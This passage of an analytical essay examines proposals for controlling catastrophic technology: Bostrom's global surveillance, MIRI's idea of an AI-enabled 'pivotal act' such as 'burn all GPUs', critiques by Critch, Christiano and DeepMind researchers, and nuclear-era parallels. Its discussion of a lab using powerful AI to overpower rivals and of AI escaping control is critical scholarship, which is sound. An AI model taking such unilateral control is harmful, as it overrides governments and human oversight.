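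Bostrom says that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would have been roughly $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), or 0.8 percent at purchasing-power parity (around $135 trillion), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. Market rates are the better measure for cameras, chips and data centers, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing-power parity is better for the wages of local officers. Economic growth has since brought the share down to about 1 percent even at market rates.

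Bostrom assumes the $140 figure and does not say how he arrived at it. It comes to 38 cents a day for the device, data, analysis and police response. That buys hardly any human attention, so the price is plausible only if AI does nearly all the watching. He adds that the system would probably pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. But these savings depend on using it against burglars and fraudsters from the beginning, a much wider purpose than stopping the destruction of cities.

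### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom thinks it could be too late to build surveillance and stronger global governance once a black ball appears. The superpowers lived in fear of nuclear annihilation throughout the Cold War, and the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons, yet governments managed only limited disarmament. International agreements can take decades, and a reliable surveillance network would take many years to build. But there might be only hours or days of warning if a laboratory published a result and a blogger explained how anybody could use it for mass destruction.

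Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this creates a risk of turnkey totalitarianism, in which a later ruler uses a surveillance system built for limited purposes to take total control. He quotes the civil-liberties writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that if every home had cameras that worked only with a warrant, the authorities might respect the law for years, but the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous took over.

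Bostrom hopes that good design could reduce the danger. Under structured transparency, each party would learn only the specific facts it is entitled to, and the system would run only if several independent parties agreed. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. He also argues that a well-meant project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one begun in a crisis. Congress's quick passage of the USA PATRIOT Act gives some support to his fear of what governments build in a hurry. But a crisis is also when a government would be most tempted to remove the safeguards from a system it already had. In a note, he concedes that even a system that was never abused might inspire others to build copies without the democratic safeguards, which would spread the kind of surveillance the project was meant to prevent. He adds that some increase in the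 risk of totalitarianism might still be worth accepting.

Global governance also raises the problem of who governs. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if a single superpower became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everybody else in a dire emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate. He describes this as meeting the requirement but does not recommend it. Still, the hypothesis specifies only what such a power must be able to do, and does not supply the limits on power that concerned Hayek.

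### A reason without a verdict

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, as the longtermists who defended him against Cremer and Kemp pointed out, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against surveillance and global governance. Besides the danger from despots, he warns that an intolerant majority could leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow experiments that would show a better way. This last danger is essentially Popper's worry about mistakes that nobody can discover.

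Bostrom says the reason for surveillance is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Someone who gives it a 10 percent chance therefore has about a tenth as much reason to support surveillance as someone who is certain of it. The burdens of a standing surveillance system do not shrink in the same way, because people would bear them whether or not the hypothesis is true.

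Bostrom's case is also limited in purpose. It supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, an aim quite different from the disputed ideals of Popper's utopian planner. But a camera around everybody's neck would record everything, and only the operators' rules would confine its use to preventing catastrophes.

### Would faster progress be safer?

Some defenders of political liberty and open science reply that rapid, free progress is the better protection. If every dangerous technology has an antidote somewhere in the urn, a danger and its antidote are more likely to arrive together when many people draw balls at once, and the world spends less time exposed when they draw faster. Cheap vaccines, better masks or genetic improvements to the immune system could then protect people from engineered viruses without surveillance.

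But an antidote has to be distributed after it is discovered. One release can start a pandemic, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Bostrom could also answer that a virus which ordinary defenses stopped in time would not be a black ball, because a black ball devastates civilization by default. This definition makes his argument harder to refute, but the argument then has practical force only if such technologies exist, and nobody knows whether they do.

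The safety record of past inventions does not show that future inventions will be safe. Suppose people have made a billion inventions so far, and the risk per invention gave them an even chance of surviving this long. Each invention then carried a risk of about 0.7 in a billion. If a future society made three billion inventions a year at the same risk, it would face those even odds three times a year, and its chance of surviving a single year would be one in eight.

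The same critics also doubt that a world state would solve the problem. It would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, block inventions that might strengthen its opponents and develop new weapons itself. Governments also do not always solve the problems they have the power to solve. Most rich countries could abolish wasteful farm subsidies but do not, because a small, organized group benefits from them. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to a safe first strike becomes "trivial", since the authority can prohibit it, but nearly all the difficulty is in making the governance effective. His defenders can say that the strongest measures might be temporary, but then someone has to be able to take the powers back, and he does not describe how.

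### How many people want mass destruction?

Watching everybody makes sense only if enough people would use an easily obtained weapon. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, and notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Doubters answer that people can already do terrible things fairly easily and seldom do. Cults that want to end the world are small, and few of their members are likely to have the necessary skill. Terrorists with definite political aims may be open to negotiation.

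How much these doubts matter depends on the weapon. Bostrom's estimate of one in a million would mean 7,700 attackers in a population of 7.7 billion. If each destroyed a city and killed a million people, about 1,200 attacks would pass the 15 percent threshold, so the estimate leaves plenty of room for error. If the true figure were one in a hundred million, 77 attackers would kill 77 million people. That would be about as bad as the Second World War but far below the threshold, unless the economy also collapsed. With a pathogen that could kill billions from one release, a single competent attacker would be enough.

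In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply in *Global Policy*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Surveillance that crept towards totalitarianism could then produce more of the people it was meant to stop, and governments would respond with still more surveillance.

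The idea is plausible, but he supports it with a novel and general studies of totalitarian regimes, and he gives no figures on how real attackers became radicalized. Bostrom's arithmetic also suggests the effect might be modest. If halving the residual removes only 5 or 10 percent of the risk, doubling it should add only a similar amount, which an effective surveillance system could more than offset. The vicious circle would do the most damage under a system that was both oppressive and easy to evade.

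Ćirković would rather prevent the danger at its source. He wants researchers to map possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so they can identify the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can repair an engine that baffles its owner because the mechanic has a mental map of how the parts work together. But a map of the most destructive inventions would also help anyone looking for them, and Bostrom had already noted that risk assessment can create this kind of hazard. Ćirković offers his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and accepts in a note that an unlucky enough world might need something like the Panopticon.

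### What Bostrom has said since

Bostrom has not become an advocate of the Panopticon. While he was still running the Future of Humanity Institute, he told UnHerd that the possible existential risks include a "global totalitarian surveillance dystopia" that nobody could ever overthrow. On that view, a surveillance system that went wrong badly enough would be in the same class of disaster as extinction.

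He returned to the paper in a conversation with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, recorded around the time of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) and carried in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*. He said he chose the name "freedom tag" to emphasize how Orwellian the device was. Security agencies had long been able to record people's calls and messages, but they needed a human analyst to read what each suspect said. He thought AI could already analyze what everybody says and writes, and that a government could combine this with a score that penalized people for the wrong opinions. He could also imagine a benign version, like a village where everyone knows who cheats. He instinctively sided with "the punks" who defy the state, but called himself more or less agnostic about what would make the future go best. When Greenberg asked about black balls, Bostrom named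 surveillance, automated propaganda, and AI tools for designing bioweapons.

In 2025 Bostrom was still warning that civilization might destroy itself in some other way before it could try superintelligence, according to a *London Standard* interview reported in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025). In *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (Gulan Media, 2026), the interviewer asked him whether humanity already lives in a vulnerable world. Bostrom replied that AI and biotechnology were "at least a little bit off" from that stage. He was less sure about information systems, because if social media were pushing public debate towards violence, people might not notice until the process was far advanced.

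In the same interview he listed running totalitarian regimes as one way people could misuse AI. He hoped for more cooperation between the major powers, and suggested that Chinese and American investors buy shares in AI companies in each other's countries, so that each side would gain from the other's success. This would not require a world government, and it addresses the race between AI developers, which cameras around people's necks would do little to slow.

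## Pivotal acts: one group using AI to stop all the others

A more direct way to end a race between AI developers is for one of them to win it and then stop the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use the term "pivotal act" for a single action, usually imagined as AI-assisted, that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI. In theory, this requires no world government or camera on every person, but it also doesn't require anyone's consent.

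### What counts as pivotal

*Pivotal act*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives a broader formal definition that covers any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It compares AI research to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. A card that raised the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but would not qualify, and neither would a cure for cancer.

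The definition is strict because researchers are tempted to stretch it. For example, someone who wants a grant to study unemployed truck drivers can argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries start an AI arms race. People stretched the term anyway. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, it began to catch on in 2020 and spread faster after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and most of the people who adopted it had picked it up from context.

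Some of Arbital's examples don't involve attacking anyone. An AI might copy fifty researchers' minds into computers and run them 10,000 times faster, so that they could do a century of work on AI safety in under four days. Arbital also considers a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, which is roughly what Bostrom described. It lists this as only a borderline case, presumably because such a government might slow the development of those technologies without ever stopping it.

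### The argument of *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for pivotal acts in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. The political part of the argument has four steps:

1. Somebody will build an AI that can destroy the world. The chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving, so two years after the first group has this ability, five others will have it too. If the big developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth.
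2. A weak AI cannot prevent it. A sponge is perfectly safe, Yudkowsky remarks, but building one does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.
3. An AI that is powerful enough to stop everybody else is also powerful enough to kill everybody if it goes wrong. If something harmless could do the job, people could do it now without waiting for AI.
4. While only one group or a few have such an AI, they must therefore use it to stop the rest.

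For this to end well, the group must first solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend. They would have to succeed on the first try that matters, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Most of *AGI Ruin* argues that nobody is on course to manage this, so the paper describes how much a solution would have to achieve without claiming to have one.

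The first step is the most open to dispute. Yudkowsky dismisses restraint because it only buys time, but he also says that humanity could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. A long delay would provide the years, though not the retries, which makes it much more valuable than he implies.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train and run most advanced AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power a group would need to keep everyone else from building a lethal AI. All the pivotal acts he knows of are outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose without scandal, so he picked one he could honestly disown. He later said he had also wanted to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

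The example does show how much force would be involved. Destroying the world's GPUs would mean destroying the property of millions of people in nearly every country, including chips that run hospital software and teenagers' games. But because the example is a stand-in, nobody outside the group can judge the real proposal. People can argue about whether a treaty's inspectors have too much power because the treaty sets out their powers. They cannot scrutinize a pivotal act in this way if its supporters will not name it, and if the act depended on surprise, even supporters who were willing to name it could not do so beforehand.

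### What the intention does to the people who hold it

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first laboratory with a safe AGI should shut down all the others by force, and in 2022 he wrote two replies. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let careless projects continue, one of them probably would. His first reply focused on the damage the plan would do long before anyone could carry it out.

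A laboratory with this plan has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions notice and stop cooperating. As the staff grows, the feeling of "us against the world" becomes hard to keep up, and a recruit with more conventional opinions starts to look like someone who might betray the project. If the team acquires a powerful system, it will be under pressure to use it before a competitor can interfere. People who leave take knowledge of the plan with them. Rival developers learn that somebody intends to destroy their equipment and might injure them, so they hurry to build a powerful system first and take less care, which would speed up the race the plan was supposed to end.

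Critch was making a prediction, with no record of such laboratories to test it against. The Manhattan Project kept thousands of people working towards a drastic goal without breaking up, though it had the support of a government fighting a declared war. His point about recruitment resembles Hayek's argument about why the worst get on top.

Critch also thought the conclusion did not follow, because even if somebody has to stop the careless projects, it need not be an AI company acting alone at the last minute. Before it has AGI, a company will probably have other systems that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted such things were possible, and they can help bring in regulation. Critch still accepted some use of force in an emergency. He wanted humanity to have some means of shutting down AI hardware if, for instance, a country was developing AGI recklessly,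 but he did not want AI companies to prepare it.

### Acts and processes

In his second reply, Critch kept the goal of a "pivotal outcome", a large, lasting change that makes the world safe, but argued that many institutions could bring one about together through a "pivotal process". His example was an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with a built-in ability to shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if various states and companies designed, built and installed the parts separately, each in its own jurisdiction.

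Critch thought a process would be safer because it could happen "in a piecemeal fashion that doesn't change the whole world at once", and easier because it would alarm fewer people. Popper preferred piecemeal engineering for similar reasons. A country that adopted a faulty measure could repeal it, and its neighbors could learn from the mistake. Critch acknowledged that the coordination problems were enormous and did not predict that humanity would solve them.

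Yudkowsky answered that Critch had made the plan sound milder by leaving out the frightening parts. He asked who would control the shutdown equipment, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He suspected the answer was a global dictatorship, and referred Critch to George Orwell's essay on how vague political language hides brutality. Yudkowsky said nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was any less scary until Critch was more specific.

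Yudkowsky is right that a pivotal process can end in as much coercion as a pivotal act. An immune system for the whole internet must also cover the countries that voted against it. But how a system comes about affects who controls it afterwards. If twenty states each own a part, no state can easily turn the whole system against the others, and a parliament that changes its mind can switch off its country's part. The drawback is that one stubborn government may leave a gap in the defenses.

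Other defenders of pivotal acts objected to the word "safer". A policy may be unlikely to cause a disaster even if a disaster is likely to follow it. When the American drug regulator restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it avoided the harm that bad tests might have done, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Committees and extra approvals might likewise make a careful AI project harmless by making it too slow to matter. The comparison is fair, although the regulator could relax its rules within weeks, while a failed pivotal act could not be undone.

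These defenders also did not want people to treat the whole idea as villainous. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a pivotal act will be necessary. If respectable researchers have refused to discuss it for years, whoever faces the decision will have to improvise. This is a good reason to study the question openly, but it doesn't justify a company adopting the plan, which is what Critch had mostly warned against.

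### Can the danger shrink a little at a time?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, shares much of Yudkowsky's fear. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He argues that safe AI systems could lower the risk gradually by speeding up alignment research and demonstrating convincingly what unsafe systems might do. They could also take up the opportunities that a rogue AI would otherwise exploit to grow.

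Small steps can be enough if they come quickly. If the danger is five years off and each year's work on safety and regulation postpones it by 1.2 years, it will be 5.2 years off after one year and 5.4 after two, and it will never arrive. If each year's work postpones it by only half a year, it will arrive in ten years instead of five.

Yudkowsky's supporters reply that this assumes gradual progress. They argue that if a single AI could improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind within months, a series of modest delays would be useless, and only something very like a pivotal act would protect anybody. Skeptics who doubt that one AI could pull so far ahead point out that firms and countries grow fast by trading, which enriches their partners too, and that their growth slows once they make up a large part of the world economy. Carmakers and the fast-growing Asian economies have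 followed this pattern, but it may not hold for an AI that can do its own research and needs few partners.

Christiano's other objection is that the overwhelming power a laboratory would need to stop every rival would also let it "arbitrarily dictate a new world order". Yudkowsky imagines the laboratory using that power for one limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. But existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence, and Christiano expects them to respond much more forcefully than Yudkowsky assumes. He concedes that winning such restrictions through ordinary politics would be a historically unusual success, but he gives it a higher probability than Yudkowsky gives to survival overall. He says that anyone who prefers the unilateral route needs extreme confidence about how governments behave.

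Hayek's warning about unlimited power applies almost unchanged to a laboratory that had just overpowered every government. A government can dismiss a general who is pursuing one agreed goal, but the laboratory would have only its own promises to restrain it. It would also have a reason to stay in charge, because somebody could always start building chips again.

Researchers at Google's AI laboratory had similar doubts about the need for a pivotal act. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collected the views of eight team members, who spoke for themselves and not the company. They disagreed most with four claims on Yudkowsky's list, including the claim that a pivotal act is necessary. They accepted that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but not that a few people must do it in a single act. One thought Yudkowsky had the situation nearly backwards, because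 a tiny group would want to build an extremely ambitious AGI and the vast majority of people would rather they did not.

Comments from eight employees of one leading developer ranged from uncertainty to mild disagreement with Yudkowsky on whether the world could agree to hold off, and one suggested that cooperation among Western laboratories might provide enough time. Most of those who commented on his third step agreed with it, at least on his own definition of a pivotal act. The sample is small, and the employees have an obvious interest in the answer. Still, they accepted much of the technical case for alarm and did not find that it led to the political conclusion.

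### Berlin's desperate situations

Berlin conceded that desperate situations may require extreme measures, including wars and assassinations, but warned that their results are seldom what people foresaw and that they are sometimes not even likely to improve matters. In his view, those who take the risk must remember that they may be mistaken, because certainty about such measures leads to avoidable suffering for innocent people.

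Anyone who relies on this concession has to show that the situation is desperate. It would be if Yudkowsky's premises are true, but people who know the subject well dispute them. A review in Lawfare of his later book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called its central thesis "unproven". Evidence that persuades only the group that would act is also not enough. Suppose six groups have a powerful AI, as *AGI Ruin* predicts will happen within two years of the first group getting one, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly concluding that it must act now. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts by mistake is 47 percent.

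The act must also have a reasonable chance of working. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that could perform a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, though he thinks developers who got that far could probably reach 5 percent with slightly more effort. He was describing how low the bar for alignment is, not when somebody should carry out the act. But his figures show how much the case for acting depends on forecasts of risk. If any failure kills all eight billion people and success removes the danger completely, a 50 percent risk of failure means four billion expected deaths, so the act makes sense only if the chance of extinction without it is above one half. At 5 percent, the expected deaths fall to 400 million, and someone who puts the chance of extinction without the act at 10 percent would expect fewer deaths by acting. Nobody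 can measure either probability, and the calculation leaves out whatever the group does with its power afterwards.

Berlin's warning about unforeseen results is especially a problem for this plan because its supporters believe that powerful AI behaves in ways its makers cannot predict, and that they could not rehearse the act under real conditions. They can answer that doing nothing also has unforeseen results, and that even a poor chance is better than none if everyone would otherwise die. That answer is valid, but it depends entirely on being sure about the alternative, and Berlin distrusted this sort of certainty.

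An extreme measure also has to be a last resort, and in 2022 a pivotal act wasn't one, because no government had seriously tried to negotiate a halt to dangerous AI development. *AGI Ruin* gave reasons to expect that such an attempt would fail, but predicting failure is a weaker justification than having tried and failed. The institute that had promoted the argument soon decided that an agreement was worth trying.

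### From pivotal acts to a treaty

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field was very unlikely to make progress on alignment quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. In a newsletter that year, MIRI said it had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier development "for a very long time". In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the new objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. By August 2025 a researcher drawing on MIRI's work had outlined a treaty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*.

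MIRI's stated reason was technical. A pivotal act requires a group that can control a very powerful AI, and MIRI no longer expected any group to manage that in time. Anyone who believes they have solved alignment, or soon will, can therefore still make the older argument.

Yudkowsky, who did most to make the idea of a pivotal act famous, no longer supports unilateral action. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that individual action, corporate self-regulation and local bans will all fail, and that only a global treaty restricting specialized AI hardware can work. Much of the essay argues against violence by individuals, but its solution also excludes a company acting alone. He still holds, as he did in 2022, that stopping one company or one country's data center leaves all the others running. He once concluded from this that a single group would have to stop everybody at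 once, but he now thinks governments must do it together. His later standard for lawful force, that people should be able to predict and avoid it, would also rule out most pivotal acts.

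## World government, from the atomic bomb to AI

Since the atomic bomb, people have hoped that governments could jointly control a technology too dangerous for any one of them. Within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, called for a world government. Many scientists agreed that the choice was "one world or none", the slogan Thiel now reverses. In June 1946 the United States proposed a partial step toward world government.

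### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented the offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He told the delegates that they had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He took the technical part of the offer from the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which has a chapter titled "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries". Nobody could make a bomb without uranium, so an authority that controlled the supply could leave most other things alone.

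The proposed International Atomic Development Authority would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium, managed every plant that made dangerous amounts of bomb material, and held the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could still have run research reactors and some power stations under its licenses. Baruch otherwise wanted the authority to interfere as little as possible with each country's economy.

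He preferred ownership to inspection alone because ownership would have replaced a good deal of surveillance. If countries may run their own enrichment plants, inspectors have to work out what each plant is really for, but if only the authority may run them, finding any other plant is enough to prove a violation.

Baruch also wanted punishment to be guaranteed for five offenses, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, with no great power able to escape it by using its United Nations veto. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the whole system was working.

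Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Baruch's plan would have let inspectors survey Soviet uranium while America still had its bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required America to give them up before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Soviet delegates also objected to losing the veto and to letting an authority with a pro-American majority interfere in their economy. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

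Better diplomacy might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, paid close attention to their position at the United Nations but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin was already building a bomb, and his scientists tested it in August 1949.

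### Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the years of American nuclear monopoly to force the Soviet Union to accept international control. People still argue about what he proposed. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) distinguishes between attacking immediately, threatening to attack unless the Soviet government accepts controls in the belief that it probably will, and making the same threat in the belief that it probably won't.

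Perkins argues that Russell publicly held the second position from 1945 to 1947. In a speech in December 1947, Russell proposed an alliance powerful enough to invite Russia to join and go to war if it refused. He was inclined to think that Russia would give in. If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government. His conditions were that peaceful persuasion must have failed, the war must be winnable without complete exhaustion, and the resulting government must be democratic and make later wars less likely. That government would control armaments, and the Soviet Union could remain socialist.

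For Perkins, the main moral difference is that someone who expects agreement does not expect to cause a war. This is a real difference, but a threat only works if the person making it is ready to carry it out, as Russell himself said in a television interview in 1959. His expectations also changed faster than his policy. In March 1948 he offered no opinion on whether the Soviets would comply. In May he wrote to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He expected that war to devastate western Europe, but the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852* quotes him as writing, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while." He had first recommended the threat because it would probably avoid a war, and he still recommended it when he thought it probably would not. Berlin feared that people would reason this way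 about a goal so valuable that no sacrifice counted against it.

Perkins finds Russell taking the third position only in the letter. In his public statements later that year, Russell mostly called for stronger Western defenses. Perkins also accepts that Russell was wrong in 1945 about whether the West could win a nuclear war. Bostrom remarks that one dominant superpower could in theory stabilize a vulnerable world, and Russell wanted America and its allies to become roughly that kind of power. Russell's plan, like a pivotal act, had a deadline, because the threat would lose its force once a rival caught up.

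In November 1948 Russell told an audience at Westminster School that if Russia's aggressive policy continued, there were three alternatives: war before the Russians had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. None of them happened. By 1955 he was appealing to both sides in a manifesto that Albert Einstein endorsed. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* describes the manifesto as a warning about the hydrogen bomb.

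### What happened instead

Both superpowers built enough weapons to retaliate after any attack, and each was afraid to start a war. Governments agreed on partial measures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants but does not own them. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped most testing above ground, and most countries promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

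There were also some close calls. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed it was a false alarm.

Opponents of world government conclude that "one world or none" was false. They argue that the world rejected the plan, ignored Russell and survived with a patchwork of treaties, and that a government that believed Russell might have started the war he wanted to prevent. Supporters of stronger controls think the world was lucky. Similarly, Carnegie Endowment (2005) writes that Baruch's "fearful prophecy proved all too accurate" because people have had to live with nuclear terror ever since.

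The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence for either side. If the risk had been 1 percent in every year since the Soviet test, the chance of avoiding war for those seventy-seven years would have been about 46 percent, compared with 93 percent if the risk had been a tenth of that. The record therefore favors the lower figure by only two to one. At 1 percent a year, the chance of war over the next century would be 63 percent. The record is stronger evidence against Russell than against Baruch, because Russell had denied that there was any tolerable alternative to forcing the issue. Because no permanent world authority was created, we don't know whether one would have been safer than deterrence or much more dangerous.

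The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Deterrence works on governments that control their weapons and fear retaliation, but it would do little against an AI that escaped everyone's control by accident.

### Hayek's authority that can say no

Hayek wanted a global institution, which people who quote him against such institutions often leave out. In *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism* (1939), he argued that a federation with free movement of people, goods and money would leave governments with less power overall. A member state could not keep the price of its own products high if cheaper ones could freely cross the border. The federation could not easily take over economic planning either, because French farmers were unlikely to agree to pay more for fertilizer to help British chemical companies. He ended by calling "the abrogation of national sovereignties" and an effective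 international order of law the "logical consummation of the liberal programme".

Hayek made the limits clearer in the last chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*. The powers he wanted were "mainly of a negative kind". The authority must be able to say no to states that harm their neighbors, without telling anyone how to use their resources. It would need enough power to enforce its rules, but the Rule of Law would bind the authority as strictly as it bound the states. Hayek thought such a federation could begin with part of western Europe. He blamed the League of Nations' weakness on the attempt to include the whole world.

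FEE's libertarian commentary *The International Road to Serfdom* (2017) presents the same chapter as a warning that a global governing body would invite abuse, since no rival nations would be left to check it. Hayek did fear that, and his closing remark fits the commentary better than his own proposal does. He wrote that the measures that would make war impossible "may well be worse than even war itself", and he thought it reasonable to hope only for a lower risk. He plainly did not think that preventing a terrible evil justified every possible measure. But he was writing before Hiroshima, about a kind of war that some people would always survive.

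### Popper's police force

In 1947, Popper compared war to crime and argued that international institutions could suppress both. He went further in a 1992 interview with *Der Spiegel*, saying, "We should not shrink from waging war for peace." The interview appears in English in *All Life is Problem Solving* (2001), and a Spanish translation, *Entrevista con el filosofo Karl Raimund Popper* (1992), contains much the same statement. He was talking about the spread of nuclear weapons, which he said threatened the survival of mankind. He thought "the states of the civilized world that have not gone mad" should work together to stop it, using a kind of task force and, if necessary, war in its least terrible form.

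Popper repeated the comparison with crime in *Popper on Kantian Concept of War on War*, a 1993 interview about Bosnia. He argued that keeping peace between countries requires weapons for the same reason that the police need them, and that nobody gets peace within a country by compromising with criminals.

Popper was therefore willing to use force, even preventively, against a definite evil, which is awkward for critics who cite him against every coercive plan to prevent a catastrophe. But no court would have overseen his police force. The civilized states would have decided which states were civilized, and in the same interview he said that the West had freed its colonies too quickly, comparing this to leaving a kindergarten to its own devices. A coalition that sees other nations as children will find it hard to limit itself to taking away their bombs.

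He also overstated the power of the bombs that reached Cuba in 1962 by a factor of about twenty or more. He said that thirty-six had arrived, each several thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but the warheads there were about a megaton or two. His point about the danger still holds, but he was recommending wars based on estimates like this one, even though he had taught that rulers need critics to find their mistakes.

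### Kant's soulless despotism

Popper credited the idea of a "war on war" to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), but it is doubtful that the essay supports it. Kant rejected forcible interference in another state's constitution, and he rejected punitive wars between states because no state is another's superior. He did think a world republic was the rational goal. Since existing states would not accept one, he settled for a league that prevents war without ruling its members, which he called a negative substitute.

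Kant also thought that separate states, even hostile ones, were better than a universal monarchy that had absorbed them. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a "soulless despotism" first destroys the seeds of goodness and then collapses into anarchy. He thought differences of language and religion would help keep nations apart, and he hoped that competition between them could lead to a livelier peace.

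If cheap surveillance has changed politics, Kant's prediction that a world despotism would fall apart is out of date, and his warning about despotism is more alarming. A modern ruler could see what people were doing a thousand miles away, which an eighteenth-century emperor could not, so a despotism with Bostrom's cameras might survive.

Kant objected to a single state that governs everybody, and his objection is much weaker against a body with one task. Hayek also feared an "omnipotent super-state" and hoped to avoid it by limiting what the authority could do. An authority that may only forbid named acts, such as building a nuclear weapon, leaves people to decide everything else, but one that directs social life has to choose between their aims, so all of Hayek's arguments against planning apply to it. Baruch's plan falls between the two, because his authority would have run one entire industry.

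### Would a body strong enough to forbid stay out of everything else?

A list of forbidden acts has to change when technology does. Baruch admitted that the line between safe and dangerous work was "not hard and fast" and proposed that the authority keep re-examining it. With AI, the line could move a long way. Suppose a treaty bans training a system on more than 100,000 chips, and every year better methods halve the number needed for the same result. After ten years, about a hundred chips would be enough. Inspectors who started with a few enormous data centers would now have to visit universities and ordinary companies, even though the treaty's purpose was the same.

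Supporters of a federation can also widen its purpose. Federal Union, a British association founded in 1938, first wanted a federation with only enough central force to keep the peace. Milani (2016), in *From laissez-faire to supranational planning*, found in its archives that by 1945 it had come to favour radical supranational planning to guarantee social rights. Its members disagreed bitterly about this shift, which happened before they had any power to misuse.

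Something similar happened to Popper's own program. According to Shearmur (2023), in *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems*, the politician Edward Boyle pointed out that a government which only fought suffering and injustice would have no reason to provide public libraries. Popper agreed that governments could legitimately do more. Few people would call a library oppressive, and such lists of government tasks grow partly because each addition looks reasonable on its own.

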